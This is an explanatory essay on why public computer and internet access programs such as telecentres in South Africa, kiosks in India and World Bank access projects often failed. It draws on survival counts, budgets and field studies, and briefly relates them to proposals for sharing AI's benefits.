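# Public computer and internet access programs: why many failed, and what that predicts for sharing AI's benefits

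## What the access programs were and what counts as failure

Public access programs let people use a computer or the internet at a shared place outside the home. From the 1990s, governments, the World Bank, aid agencies and foundations paid for tens of thousands of these places, mostly in poorer countries and often in villages. They are usually called telecentres. A telecentre is a room, usually funded by government or donors, where a community shares computers, phones and an internet connection. People in the field use the term ICT (information and communication technology) for phones, computers, the internet and the services that run on them.

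The programs have a poor reputation. Many centers closed soon after the first grant ran out, others had hardly any visitors, and by the early 2010s many funders had moved on. But researchers who counted surviving centers and researchers who questioned users reached quite different verdicts, partly because they used "failed" to mean different things.

The record of these programs now comes up in debates about sharing AI's benefits for two reasons. The proposals again rely on public or donor money to provide a technology that people could not afford alone, and low-income countries account for less than one percent of ChatGPT use, according to the World Bank's *Small AI, Big Impact* (2026). *LLMersion* (2026), a paper proposing a cheap AI language tutor, bases part of its argument on One Laptop per Child, a program that gave schoolchildren their own laptops with little effect on test scores.

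### The kinds of center

Telecentres began in Sweden in the mid-1980s to bring telecommunications and computers to isolated rural areas, according to *From Telecentres, Community Networks to Sustainable Smart Villages and Smart Islands* (2026) by the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecoms. Britain had about 200 "telecottages" by 1997. The equivalent in the United States was the community technology center, typically a computer room that a nonprofit ran in a poor neighborhood. Argentina's government later used the same name for its own centers. Governments and donors took the model to Latin America, Africa and Asia over the 1990s and 2000s.

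A kiosk is a small telecentre, often one computer in a village, with a local operator who charges fees. Several Indian companies tried kiosks on a large scale. In 1999 a firm called S. Kumars planned to franchise 50,000 of them, each with a satellite link. 1,270 franchisees invested, and many lost their money. The India Tobacco Company did better with the e-Choupal, a single computer in a leading farmer's house, which it started in 2000. The farmer paid the electricity and phone bills and earned a commission on the crops the company bought through him.

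A cybercafé is a shop that sells computer and internet time and has no public mission. Gómez, Delgadillo and Stoll (2002), in *Community Telecentres For Development*, a study of Latin America and the Caribbean, observed that owners put cybercafés where people have money to spend and not in poor neighborhoods. It can be hard for a visitor to tell a cybercafé from a telecentre, since telecentres often charge too. Sey, Coward and colleagues (2013), in *Connecting people for development*, counted any venue as "public" if anybody could walk in, whoever owned it. Their definition includes public libraries with computers, which are important in a few countries, such as Lithuania, where 1,266 of the 1,390 venues they listed were libraries.

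The most useful count covers 25 countries and appears in the Asian Development Bank's *Public ICT Center for Rural Development* (2017).

| Venue | Urban | Rural | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybercafés | 165,819 | 16,733 | 182,552 |
| Telecentres | 8,682 | 21,867 | 30,549 |
| Public libraries | 17,858 | 9,925 | 27,783 |
| Other | 2,832 | 6,719 | 9,551 |

There were about six cybercafés for every telecentre. Nine in ten cybercafés were in towns and cities, while seven in ten telecentres were in the countryside. The 25 countries don't include India and China, so the world total was certainly higher. These numbers are rough. When Sey and colleagues sent people to check official lists in their own, smaller group of countries, about a fifth of the listed cybercafés had closed or never existed, and most of the listed libraries had no public computers.

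The programs had several sources of funding. South Africa used a universal service fund, which collects a levy from telecom companies to pay for service in places they would not otherwise serve. Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC), the UN's development program and the Dutch government also contributed. Sri Lanka's centers, called *nenasalas*, were a $7.4 million part of a larger project that had World Bank financing. According to Akhtar Badshah of Microsoft, the company joined IDRC and the Swiss development agency in 2005 to found telecentre.org, a support network for people running centers.

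### The case for sharing machines

The argument for this spending started from the "digital divide", the gap between people and countries that have and use digital technology and those that do not. In 2011, 70.2 percent of people in developed countries were online, compared with 24.4 percent in developing countries. Funders expected that people without access would miss out on jobs, schooling and public services as these moved online, and that access would improve their economic, social and political lives.

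ITU named two obstacles, missing connections and cost, and shared use was a way to address both. In 2008, a satellite link to a remote village in the Andes or Nepal cost $250 a month or more, which almost no household there could pay. Split among 200 regular users, $250 comes to $1.25 each, but the plan was fragile because with ten users each share would be $25.

Planners usually also assumed that the subsidy could be temporary. They expected villagers to try the computers, learn what they were useful for and begin to pay, so that in time a market for the service would develop around the center. The Asian Development Bank describes this as the common, often unstated, premise of rural programs.

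Gómez and colleagues promoted telecentres but doubted that the digital divide was mainly a lack of equipment. They called it "nothing more than an expression of social, economic and political inequalities", which installing machines could not close. They thought a community had to organize around its own problems first and then find uses for the technology. This disagreement recurs in most later writing about the programs. A center should help whoever walks in if the gap is mainly one of equipment, but people who were already ahead will tend to benefit most if the gap reflects older inequalities.

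### One center and its budget

South Africa's telecentres were fairly typical of those operating around 2000. Each cost about $30,000, according to ITU News' *Multipurpose Community Telecentres*, and most had four computers, four telephone lines, a printer, a copier and a television. Community groups and women's organizations owned most of them. In the townships, phone calls made money, and accredited computer training seems to have made more.

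In August 2000 there were 63 of these centers, and an estimated 5,000 were needed. The fund behind them received about $2.1 million a year. At $30,000 each, 5,000 centers would have used about 70 years of that income, not counting salaries. The responsible agency concentrated on building a few good models for others to copy.

Staffing was thin nearly everywhere. *Telesupport Experiment for Agricultural Information Management in West Bengal, India* (Goswami, Ghosh Roy and Ghose, 2010) describes a center in the Nadia district that opened with European Union money. A single operator with a degree in agriculture ran the center from ten to five, six days a week, and was also responsible for taking a laptop around the nearby villages.

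An invented budget shows what it would take for such a center to support itself, as planners expected, once the grant ended. Suppose a village center has four computers, keeps the Nadia hours and charges 50 cents an hour. If every machine is always in use, it takes in about $365 a month. The operator costs $120, the connection $120, and electricity, paper and repairs $60, for a total of $300, which leaves a small surplus. But the computers last about four years and cost $900 each, so the center must also save $75 a month to replace them. That raises its costs to $375, and it loses money even when completely full. If it is half full, it cannot even pay for the operator and the connection.

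Financial sustainability means a center's ability to cover both its running costs and the replacement of its equipment without the original grant. The Asian Development Bank calls a center that meets only its running costs "operationally" sustainable, which describes the invented center when it is full. The source of the money does not matter to the definition, so a library that gets a reliable sum from the town budget every year is sustainable without charging anyone. Many sponsors meant something narrower, that users' fees alone would cover the center's costs, because government and donor money tends to be unreliable.

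### Five senses of failure

A critic who calls a telecentre a failure may mean that it closed, that few people used it, that better-off people got most of the benefit, that using it brought no measurable gain, or that commercial alternatives replaced it. Each claim needs different evidence.

Closure is the easiest kind of failure to check. The Asian Development Bank calls a center resilient if it is still running after four years, the standard life of a computer. But staying open is weak evidence of any other kind of success, because a ministry can keep paying for a center that nobody visits. Closure doesn't always hurt users either, since cybercafés in cities often go out of business and their customers use another one. In its study, the bank judges a center by whether it produces lasting benefits while it is open, even if it later closes.

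Low use means too few people come to justify the expense. The Nadia center is a clear case. Goswami and colleagues call the number of visitors to the fixed center negligible. People did want advice, though, and they asked the operator more than 80 questions about crops and animals during rounds with the laptop.

Elite capture means that the better-off, better educated or better connected take most of a benefit meant for everyone or for the poor. Sometimes this is deliberate. Gómez and colleagues report local leaders fighting for control of telecentres, and a community in Ecuador where the men shut the center down to protect their own power. It also happens unintentionally, because someone who reads well, has used a keyboard before and can spare the fee will get more out of an hour at a computer. Most of the users that Sey and colleagues describe were young, urban, male and of middle social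 standing. The researchers respond that young people are a country's future and that wider access helps everyone in the long run. That may be right, but it does not meet the goal of a donor who paid to reach the rural poor.

A center that brought no measurable gain left its users with no better test scores, incomes or health than they would have had without it. Establishing this takes a good comparison group, which most centers lacked. *Literature Review on the Impact of Public Access* (Sey and Fellows, 2009) concluded that the public access model was not living up to expectations, but added that this was not necessarily because it had no effect, since such effects are very hard to identify and measure. A finding of no gain is therefore strong evidence if it comes from an experiment, but almost worthless as evidence if nobody measured the effects.

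A program is superseded when the market meets the program's goal first. Mobile phones superseded centers whose main business was calls and messages, and by 2017 the Asian Development Bank thought it would hardly make sense to open a center for access alone. But some centers lost visitors because they had done their job, and those centers were not superseded. About three quarters of the former users whom Sey and colleagues surveyed left after they got their own computer and connection, and 35 percent had first used the internet at a public venue.

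Suppose that the invented village center closes in its fifth year because two computers break and there is no money to replace them. By then, forty girls who had never touched a keyboard have learned to use one, and a dozen of them have office jobs in the district town. The center failed to stay open, but it produced a real gain. A second center, in the district town, is still open after ten years and full every evening. Its users are the sons of shopkeepers and officials, who play games on computers that a donor bought for farm laborers. This center would be recorded as a success if the measure were the number of open centers or visitors.

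Gómez and colleagues describe telecentres that pursued revenue to the point that they became cybercafés, which were commercially viable but of no use to the poorest. They proposed funding telecentres from the social budget, as governments do for schools and hospitals, which nobody expects to pay for themselves. The Nadia project ended without becoming sustainable, but Goswami and colleagues credit it with empowering local people, especially Muslim women. The evidence for that empowerment is thin because two of the three authors ran the project, and their own count of clients shows 34 men and 8 women.

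### Users against funders

By 2007 funders had enough doubts that IDRC and the Gates Foundation commissioned a five-year study, which Sey and colleagues published in 2013. Its sponsors wrote that many funders had the impression that the facilities were underused and that people played games there. But when interviewers questioned about 5,000 users in Bangladesh, Brazil, Chile, Ghana and the Philippines, 48 percent said they came mainly because they had no computer or internet access elsewhere. More than half said they would use computers less if the venues closed, and more than half reported benefits for their education. Sey and colleagues also defended the games and chatting, arguing that people pick up computer skills that way and keep up ties that later help them find work.

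This is good evidence that people valued the venues, but much weaker evidence that donors' money was well spent. The interviewers found these users at the venues, so they were people for whom the venues worked, and the users estimated the benefits themselves. Of the 1,247 venues in the sample, 849 were cybercafés and only 236 were telecentres, 148 of them in Bangladesh, so much of the favorable evidence comes from shops that no donor paid for. The authors conclude that public access contributes to what people achieve, but do not claim that it produces particular results.

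The evidence against the programs is incomplete. Sponsors tend to write their reports shortly after launch, while hopes are still high, and the Asian Development Bank complains that failed programs are soon forgotten, with no record of what happened. Published accounts therefore probably make the centers look better than they were, and a count of closures leaves out whatever people learned before the centers closed.

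## How many centers and projects survived

The most useful follow-up counts come from South Africa, a group of villages in southern India, and the World Bank's evaluators. Failure rates differ so much, even within one area, that no single rate describes telecentres as a whole. In one part of Tamil Nadu, about nine in ten privately owned kiosks had closed within four years, while most of those run by a local charity were still open.

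### South Africa's state telecentres

The South African telecentres that cost about $30,000 each belonged to the Universal Service Agency, a small public body that Parliament set up in 1996 to extend phone service to people apartheid had left without it. In *Reviewing Universal Access in South Africa*, Benjamin (2001) traced what happened to all 65 centers the agency had opened by the end of 2000. He used a national survey, the agency's records, interviews and his own observations, and the agency's fieldworkers helped him sort the centers into categories. Fifty telecentre managers then checked the results at a workshop in March 2001.

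| Condition in early 2001 | Centers |
|---|---|
| Phones and computers both working | 30 |
| Computers working but no phone | 12 |
| Phones working but no computers | 2 |
| Not operating | 21 |

The agency had supplied every center with phones and computers when it opened, but fewer than half still offered both. Only five had a working internet connection. Visitors rarely used even working computers at centers where nobody on the staff knew much about them, and some centers had never connected their modems.

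Losing a third of the centers was a bad result, even for a new kind of service in poor areas, because the centers were young. The agency opened one in the program's first year, had 18 by the end of the second and reached 65 after four, so 47 of the 65 had been open for about two years or less when Benjamin counted them. Hardly any had reached the age of four, when computers usually need replacing, and neither the agency nor the centers had budgeted for new ones.

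Benjamin followed up the 21 centers that had stopped operating and gave each a main cause. Burglars stole most or all of the equipment from four. Four had technical problems, mainly because they had no electricity supply or never received a phone line. Four were badly managed, and another four had debts they could not pay, mostly phone bills of many thousands of rand. At three, community factions fought over who should own the center. One burned down. One shared a building with a community radio station and lost its equipment when the station's creditors repossessed the building.

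No cause accounts for more than four closures, so solving any one problem, such as theft or debt, would have saved at most a fifth of the lost centers. The categories also overlap. Benjamin could not tell whether the phone debts came from fraud, incompetence or the phone company's mistakes, and a better manager might have prevented several of the closures he attributed to other causes. After talking with telecentre managers, he concluded that an energetic and trusted manager mattered most, though managers may be biased on that question.

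Benjamin thought that around a third of the centers had a reasonable chance of supporting themselves, which is half the share that was still open. Of the 62 centers for which he had answers about finances, 23 took in more than their immediate expenses. Twenty paid the manager a salary, and the rest ran on unpaid work.

Sixty percent of the 15 private centers made an operating profit, compared with 30 percent of the 50 owned by community groups, although their equipment was in much the same state. Eleven of the private centers were "mini-telecentres", each a movable cabinet with one computer, a combined printer and copier, and two prepaid phones that could not run up a bill. A mini-telecentre cost R15,000, and the owner paid half. The community groups all had full centers, which cost R150,000 to R250,000 and which they received free. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of private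 ownership from the effects of a cheaper center or of owners investing their own money.

Success also varied by province, but not in line with wealth. All five centers in Gauteng, the richest province, counted as successful, but so did more than 80 percent of those in the Northern Province, one of the two poorest. None of the five in the Northern Cape did. Benjamin tentatively attributes the differences to the agency's own staff. Each of its three fieldworkers looked after three provinces, and one, whom Benjamin thought impressive, had covered all the provinces that did best after Gauteng. But the manager or the fieldworker judged whether a center was successful, so an optimistic fieldworker would have produced the same pattern.

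The program continued slowly. Lewis (2013), in *Universal Access and Service Interventions in South Africa*, reports that the agency had 111 centers by 2005, against an original target of 4,000. In a written reply to the Parliament of South Africa (2010), the communications minister put the total at 156, said the agency had needed to renew the equipment, and promised 100 more centers.

The 100 did not appear. *USAASA telecentre fail revealed* (2012), from the South African technology news site ITWeb, reported figures that a later minister, Dina Pule, gave the National Assembly in August 2012 in answer to another question. The agency had planned more than 280 centers since 2006 and had built 160, of which 96 were operating.

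The agency probably did much worse than ITWeb's estimate that it had met just over half its target. The totals of 156 centers in 2010 and 160 in 2012 appear to include the 111 centers from before 2006. If so, the agency added about 50 in roughly seven years, less than a fifth of what it had planned.

The 96 operating centers were 60 percent of the total, compared with 68 percent in 2001, and the agency reached that share only after diverting its 2007–08 money to repairing old centers. Pule's reasons why the other 64 were not operating include theft, vandalism, obsolete equipment, unpaid suppliers, fires during protests and the collapse of management committees. Parts of some buildings had become taverns. Some of the 64 had never opened because builders had not finished them.

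Pule blamed the agency, which had gone through more than three chief executives in six years and lacked people who could manage projects of this kind. ITWeb had earlier reported that the agency paid R15 million to a contractor that had delivered one of the 20 centers due that quarter. Years later, agency officials were still telling Parliament that vandalism and burglary had made the telecentre model hard to sustain, according to the Parliamentary Monitoring Group's *Broadband accessibility & SA Connect*.

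### Village kiosks in Tamil Nadu

The Sustainable Access in Rural India project, or SARI, began in November 2001 in the countryside around Melur, in Tamil Nadu, India. It was one of the first projects in India to aim for village kiosks that would support themselves as businesses. Villagers paid for computer lessons, email, web browsing and help with government services. n-Logue Communications, a start-up that grew out of the project, gave the kiosks technical and business support.

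In *Sustainability Failures of Rural Telecenters*, Best and Kumar (2008) followed 36 kiosks that private operators opened between November 2001 and February 2004. By May 2005, 32 of them had closed. A local nongovernmental organization (NGO) opened and ran 42 more in the same area, most of which kept operating.

In one analysis of n-Logue kiosks, how long a kiosk lasted was most strongly linked to how satisfied its operator was with the company. Kiosks whose operators were happy with n-Logue's support stayed open about a year longer on average. Of the operators interviewed, 85 percent named money as a major reason for closing. Kiosks also lasted longer if the owner already had computer training or the kiosk had a separate trained operator. Satisfaction may partly reflect how well a kiosk was doing, since operators who were losing money had reason to be unhappy with the company that was supposed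 to help them.

The same two researchers published slightly different figures elsewhere. The Communication Initiative's *Social Impact and Diffusion of Telecenter Use* summarizes a paper in which they surveyed the kiosks' users, who came from only about 5 percent of village households. When they returned to the area in July 2005, they found that 29 of 35 private kiosks had closed and all 42 NGO kiosks were operating. Oddly, the later count has fewer closures, possibly because a few kiosks had reopened or the researchers classified one or two differently. On either count, more than four in five private kiosks had closed.

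SARI offers a better comparison than most because both groups of kiosks operated in the same local economy over the same years. But nobody assigned kiosks to owners at random, and the two kinds of owner respond differently to losses. A self-employed operator who loses money every month will close, and should, while an NGO can keep going because it has other income or because members of its self-help groups will work for low pay.

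This may also explain why private ownership looks good in South Africa and bad in India. Benjamin compared profits, and the private owners made more. Best and Kumar compared survival, and many of the South African community centers would also have counted as surviving because their managers worked without pay.

Some closures are normal. The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *Capturing Technology for Development* (2011) cites an estimate that only 38 percent of information technology start-ups in the United States survive for four years. American start-ups are a poor match for village kiosks, so this is only a rough benchmark. The South African closures, a third of the total at an average age of perhaps two years, are roughly what one would expect of new small businesses in this field, but the private kiosks in Tamil Nadu did much worse.

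Neither count measures how many people lost something when a center closed. Benjamin found that most South African centers kept no record of their users, and the agency never studied them. He had seen some evidence from centers with computer courses of people learning a skill and then finding a job, but he said it was too early to judge the program's wider social effect.

### The World Bank's access projects

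The World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group, which reports to the bank's directors rather than its managers, counted projects, not centers. It reviewed all the ICT work of the bank and its sister institutions from 2003 to 2010, totaling $4.2 billion. Twenty-four of the bank's investment projects aimed to extend service to areas that lacked it. Seven of these helped governments set up universal service funds or similar bodies. The other 17 paid for the service itself, nearly all through output-based aid, in which a company receives its subsidy only after delivering the service.

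The evaluators called the record poor. Eleven of the 24 projects had missed their objectives or been canceled by the bank. Two had fully achieved their objectives, and four had only just started. The other seven presumably achieved some of their objectives.

The evaluators also wrote that only 30 percent of the projects with this aim had achieved their objectives, a figure several blogs repeated. It does not follow from the counts. The two good projects are 8 percent of all 24 and 10 percent of the 20 that were old enough to judge. Reaching 30 percent requires counting six of the 20 as successes, the two good projects plus four of the seven middling ones. The evaluators may have done something like that, but this is a guess. Of the 20 projects, 55 percent failed and between 10 and 45 percent succeeded, depending on how many of the middling ones are counted as successes.

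Telecom investments by the International Finance Corporation (IFC), the part of the World Bank Group that invests in private companies, did far better. The evaluators reviewed 22 of them from a random sample and found that three quarters had achieved their objectives for access and use, compared with 30 percent of the access projects. This gap does not settle whether markets work better than subsidies, because IFC backed phone companies that expected to make a profit, while the access projects were meant to reach places where such companies did not expect one. The evaluators also judged that IFC had made a significant contribution in only 13 of the 22 cases, and that many of the others would have gone ahead without its money.

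Because mobile phones spread much faster than planners had predicted, IFC's companies signed up more customers than expected, and their projects counted as successes. The same growth left the access projects without a purpose, and many of them counted as failures.

In their published response, the bank's managers argued that almost nobody had foreseen how quickly competition would bring phones within reach of the poor, and that the bank had often canceled a subsidy scheme because people no longer needed it, not because the scheme was bad. The evaluators' findings partly support this. In seven projects, the bank's money had become unnecessary because companies had extended their phone service or governments had built up their own funds. Even if all seven were among the 11 failures, at least four need another explanation. The evaluators mainly blamed agencies' lack of capacity to design and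 run a tender, but also bureaucratic hurdles and the arrangements for managing the funds, which caused delays.

David McKenzie, a research economist at the World Bank, made a more basic criticism on the bank's Development Impact blog. He wrote that the evaluators had hardly ever asked what would have happened without the projects. They credited reforms that the bank supported in Armenia with raising mobile penetration from 10 percent in 2005 to 85 percent in 2009, when mobile phones were spreading almost everywhere. They also judged each project by the targets in its loan documents, which a project can meet because of outside events or miss despite doing a great deal of good.

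McKenzie is right about the method, but his objection weakens the favorable findings about reform more than the unfavorable ones about access. Without a comparison group, no one can say how much of Armenia's growth the reforms caused. But we don't need a comparison group to know that a subsidy that was never paid out had no effect on anyone's phone service. The seven projects in the middle are doubtful because some service did arrive, but companies might have provided it anyway.

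A later account also overstated the evaluation's criticism. At a 2012 conference in Atlanta, Rohan Samarajiva of LIRNEasia (2012), a Sri Lankan telecom policy think tank, heard a speaker claim that the evaluators had labeled 80 percent of the $4.2 billion a failure. He objected on the think tank's blog that their harsh criticism applied only to the targeted access efforts. After looking again at the speaker's paper, he conceded that he might have got the 80 percent wrong. As he read it, the paper implied that all of the spending had failed.

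Neither version can be right, because the bank lent $875 million to the sector, apart from broad policy loans, and the access projects were only part of that. Even if all $875 million had been wasted, the loss would have been about a fifth of the $4.2 billion.

### Phones that arrived first

In 2006 the World Bank's board approved a rural development program in Guatemala that included $15.7 million to extend ICT services to the countryside through output-based aid. The loan needed approval from the country's congress and took 18 months to take effect. An amendment to fund the unit that would do the work took another 12 months. Three agencies shared the job, and a new government changed how the project was run. By the time the agencies were ready to start, private companies were already offering mobile service in the project area, and the government canceled the ICT part of the program.

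Mobile subscriptions in Guatemala grew from 8 million when the board approved the program to 18 million in late 2009. IFC, the bank's sister institution, contributed to this growth by approving loans to the mobile company Comcel in the same period.

Rural Guatemalans may not have lost much. If the subsidy had gone out on time, some of it would probably have paid companies to build what they built a year or two later without it. The cancellation counts against the bank as a failed project, but it may have been the best use of the $15.7 million still available. The villages that companies reached last did go without service for a year or two longer because of the delay, and nobody has measured that loss.

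In Bangladesh, too, mobile penetration rose from less than 1 percent to 46 percent by 2010, and the bank dropped its plan for a universal access strategy.

In South Africa, phones overtook the telecentres soon after they opened. The country had 535,000 cellphone subscribers in 1995 and 2.5 million in 1998, and prepaid service then made cellphones available to people without bank accounts. In the 1999 household survey, 83 percent of households could walk to a phone within half an hour. Benjamin estimated that the figure was about 90 percent by 2001, and that the 65 telecentres had contributed almost nothing to it.

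The cellphone company Vodacom's license required it to install 22,000 lines in disadvantaged areas. It did this through phone shops, which were shipping containers with five to ten phones that local owners ran for profit. By the start of 2001 there were more than 2,000 of them, and Vodacom claimed that over 95 percent made money. Benjamin thought they were a much better way of supplying phone calls than telecentres, but disclosed that Vodacom funded the research center where he worked. Because Vodacom opened the shops to satisfy a government license, they aren't a pure case of the market beating the state. But Lewis shows that the cellphone companies later went far beyond what their licenses required, and Vodacom alone had 118,000 community phones in 2009.

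The government's other large effort, home phone lines, fared no better than the telecentres. Telkom's license required the fixed-line company to install 2.69 million lines in five years, and it almost did. According to Lewis, it later disconnected about 2 million of them, apparently because customers could not pay the bills. By the 2011 census, 89 percent of households had a cellphone, and only 6 percent of Black households had a fixed line. Lewis concludes that market forces expanded access far more than the programs meant to expand it.

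Mobile phones could make shared phones obsolete too. In one African country, a program that IFC advised helped villagers set up as phone operators and sell calls to their neighbors. It had no operators in 2008 and about 7,000 by 2010. The planners had assumed that most rural people could not afford their own phones, but prices fell and many people bought one. Use of the village phones declined. People had valued them for safety and for keeping in touch with relatives, but most people interviewed in the evaluators' field study reported no particular improvement in their business.

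All of this concerns phone calls; internet access spread much more slowly. According to Attwood, Diga and colleagues (2013), in *Telecentre functionality in South Africa*, 18 percent of South Africans used the internet in 2010, up from 5.4 percent in 2000. They accept that telecentres keep failing and that smartphones may make them pointless, but argue for keeping some form of public computer access and changing its business model.

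Phones replaced telecentres for making calls, but in 2010 they had not yet replaced them for using a computer. The telecentres were mostly not meeting the need for computer access, though. In Benjamin's 2001 count, five of the 65 had a working internet connection.

### Money that stayed in the funds

A count of closures includes only centers that were built, so it misses the larger failure in several countries, which was that the money was never spent.

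Universal service funds were supposed to be a more dependable source of money than donors. Telecom companies paid their levies, but governments often could not spend the money. In Brazil, about $4 billion accumulated because of delays in writing the rules for using the fund, according to the World Bank Independent Evaluation Group. Senegal's government had so much unspent money of its own that it no longer needed the World Bank's.

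South Africa's fund collected R636 million between 1999 and 2008 and spent R227 million, or about 35 percent. Lewis adds that the money was poorly spent. The law had not authorized the agency to use the fund for telecentres, and the agency seems never to have published a financial statement for the fund.

One of South Africa's better ideas was to subsidize small local companies that would offer phone service in neglected areas. The regulator licensed seven in the first round, in 2004 and 2005, but none were operating by early 2008. Each was to get R5 million a year for three years, but starting such a company cost at least $5 million. The communications minister gave up on the idea in 2009. The one success claimed for the companies in a 2010 reply to Parliament was that they had pushed the big mobile companies into serving the same areas.

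The spending did not recover. Rasool (2012) reported in *R220m of USAF untouched* that about 98 percent of the fund's money went unspent that year. The minister said the government had to account for every cent and so needed a plan first. Most of these countries had much the same problem, because rules that stop officials from wasting money also stop those without the staff to write a tender from spending any.

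Chile and Pakistan did better. A World Bank-funded study led Chile to change the scope of its telecom fund and how companies bid for its subsidies. In 2011 the evaluators expected broadband to reach more than 90 percent of the rural population by February 2012. Pakistan handed its fund to a professionally managed nonprofit company that awarded subsidies transparently. In four years the company committed more than 60 percent of the money it had collected, and the subsidies brought phone service to remote villages and fiber-optic lines to several provinces. The evaluators also found encouraging results in Mongolia and Uganda.

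These successes in distributing money and building networks are more limited than they may seem. The Chilean figure was a forecast of how many people could get broadband, not how many would use it. Pakistan's 60 percent was money committed, not all of which had been spent. Still, both countries had the same kind of fund as Brazil and South Africa, and theirs produced some results. The evaluators describe differences in who managed the fund and how it chose whom to pay, both of which a government can change.

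South Africa still has this problem. ITWeb's *Parly committee flags concerns about USAASA operations* (2026) reported that members of Parliament's communications committee visited the agency in January 2026 and complained that its projects kept falling behind schedule and that money meant to connect neglected communities often went unspent. The agency had worked under a series of interim boards since 2018 and had no permanent chief executive. Its staff said they had last received laptops and cellphones about ten years earlier.

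Kenya's public digital hubs for young people are a more recent example of the problem. Radio Generation's *Empty digital hubs raise concern as youth wait for access* (2026) describes a parliamentary hearing in April 2026 at which members reminded the government of its promise to have every hub operating by December 2025. Some buildings still lacked staff, and the power company was due to finish connecting the electricity in June.

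## Why operators could not keep centers open

Most operators who closed their private kiosks around Melur cited money problems as a major reason. Researchers who spent weeks in village kiosks heard much the same and learned why money ran short. Many sponsors expected operators to live on fees from people who could pay very little, using equipment that nobody nearby could repair.

### How the researchers chose their kiosks

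Kuriyan and Toyama's *Review of Research on Rural PC Kiosks* (2007) gives the broadest account of this fieldwork. Over three years, their group surveyed 300 kiosks, visited 200 run by 20 agencies, and interviewed 100 operators in depth. They worked mostly in India, but also in Ghana and Kenya. They estimated that India had about 15,000 kiosks, so they visited roughly one in 75. Rangaswamy (2009), who studied how operators tried to turn kiosks into small businesses, cites an estimate of 150 kiosk projects in the country. Kuriyan and Toyama warn that their sampling was biased and that its large size does not guarantee statistical significance.

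*Information and Communications Technologies for Development* (Parthasarathy, Punathambekar and colleagues, about 2005), a smaller study, compared the costs, revenues and benefits of five Indian projects. The team sent one researcher to each project for five weeks. Typically, the project's own staff chose one successful and one unsuccessful kiosk for the researcher to study closely. The team also included only projects whose managers agreed to cooperate. The comparison can show how much a good kiosk differed from a bad one, but not what a typical kiosk was like, and managers could have steered researchers away from the worst.

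Kendall and Singh (2012), in *Performance of Internet Kiosks in Rural India*, had the most systematic sample. They analyzed six months of revenue in 2004 from 74 kiosks in four states, all supported by n-Logue, the company behind the Melur kiosks. They drew the sample at random, but only from kiosks with complete records for the six months, which excluded any that closed during that period.

Fieldwork of this kind is good evidence of how a center got into trouble, but closure counts are better evidence of how many did.

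### What it took to pay one salary

South Africa's state telecentres had very little room for error. The agency paid nothing toward their running costs, so the manager's salary had to come out of fees. Managers who drew a salary usually got between R500 and R1,000 a month. Phone calls were by far the most popular service, and the center's share of the price depended on which company supplied its phones. For most of the period Benjamin studied, a customer on a Vodacom phone paid 60 cents a unit, of which the operator kept 20. On a Telkom line, the customer paid about 62 cents and the operator kept about 2.

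To earn R500 a month, an operator who kept 20 cents a unit had to sell 2,500 units, or 100 on each of 25 working days. An operator who kept 2 cents a unit had to sell 25,000, or 1,000 a day.

That left nothing for new equipment, which nobody had budgeted for. The owner of a mini-telecentre would have had to save R312.50 a month to replace its R15,000 cabinet after four years.

| Each month | Vodacom phones | Telkom lines |
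|---|---|---|
| Units sold to pay a R500 salary | 2,500 | 25,000 |
| Units sold to pay the salary and replace equipment | 4,063 | 40,625 |
| What customers must spend on calls to cover both | R2,438 | R25,188 |

The mini-telecentres used Vodacom phones, so the Telkom column shows what the same equipment would have required on fixed lines. The column understates the requirement because it omits the monthly rental Telkom charged for each line. Benjamin thought it almost impossible to make a profit on Telkom phones. At some centers the agency installed more lines than anybody used, and at one, Makuleke, the rental contributed to the phone company cutting the center off.

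Copying, typing and computer courses also brought in money, so calls did not have to cover every expense. But the table also leaves out electricity, paper and insurance. Of the 34 centers that answered Benjamin's questions about their finances, only six had insurance, although burglary was one of the most common reasons for closing. A full telecentre also had much more equipment to replace.

Parthasarathy and colleagues give comparable figures for Rural E-seva, a government project in the West Godavari district of Andhra Pradesh. Self-help groups of people from the poorest families ran its 47 main kiosks. It also had 103 smaller "service delivery points" in existing phone booths. A dollar was worth about 50 rupees.

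| | Main kiosk | Service delivery point |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to set up | Rs 225,000–275,000 | Rs 50,000 |
| Monthly costs, including loan | Rs 6,000–8,000 | Rs 2,100–2,600 |
| Monthly revenue | Rs 5,000–15,000 | Rs 1,400–1,500 |

The delivery points lost between Rs 600 and Rs 1,200 a month. Parthasarathy and colleagues call all the main kiosks commercially viable, but their figures show that a kiosk taking in Rs 5,000 a month could not cover even the lowest costs. At least half of those costs was a monthly loan repayment of Rs 4,000, so a weak kiosk could cover its remaining costs once it had repaid the loan. But at that rate the larger loan, Rs 175,000, would take 44 months to repay even without interest, and by then the computers would be nearly worn out.

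Kuriyan and Toyama found a similar gap in a survey of 50 operators in three Andhra Pradesh projects, including the delivery points. Kiosks in the larger towns made an average profit of Rs 8,453 a month, while the more rural ones lost money on average. But they found that some kiosks did well because they were remote and villagers would pay to avoid a long trip. Drishtee, a company that franchised kiosks, gave a site a higher score the farther it was from a main road. The researchers draw no general rule, but distance probably helps only where enough people have money to spend.

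### How kiosks drifted toward richer customers

Akshaya was a state project in Kerala with more than 600 centers in one district, Malappuram. The government expected the local entrepreneurs who ran the centers to cover their costs and help develop the area. Kuriyan and Toyama use an ethnographic study of Akshaya to explain why one operator could rarely do both.

Operators had monthly bills and could pay them only by selling something. Families with money to spend were more educated, had used computers before and wanted advanced services on modern equipment. Poorer families often needed a lot of outreach before an operator could find a service useful to them, and that work took time and brought in little money.

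At Rural E-seva, a person paid Rs 200 for basic computer lessons but only Rs 5 to file a complaint with the government or apply for a certificate. An operator who was Rs 1,000 short at the end of the month needed five more students or 200 more complaints.

A center's customers also affected who else felt welcome. Wealthier customers liked a smart, modern place and were not drawn to one that served the poor, while poorer villagers felt uncomfortable in the kind of place where wealthier people went for new technology. An operator who advertised to one group therefore tended to put off the other. Kuriyan and Toyama compare serving both to running a soup kitchen in the same room as a five-star restaurant. An operator who set out to serve the poor could end up running a computer school without deciding to turn anyone away.

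Kuriyan and Toyama found that entrepreneurs left to themselves seemed to play down services to the poorest, which nobody paid them to provide. Profits from the courses could in theory have paid for this outreach, and some successful operators did use another business to support a kiosk, but most had little profit to spare. Politicians added to the pressure, because opponents could attack a project either for neglecting the poor or for ignoring its costs.

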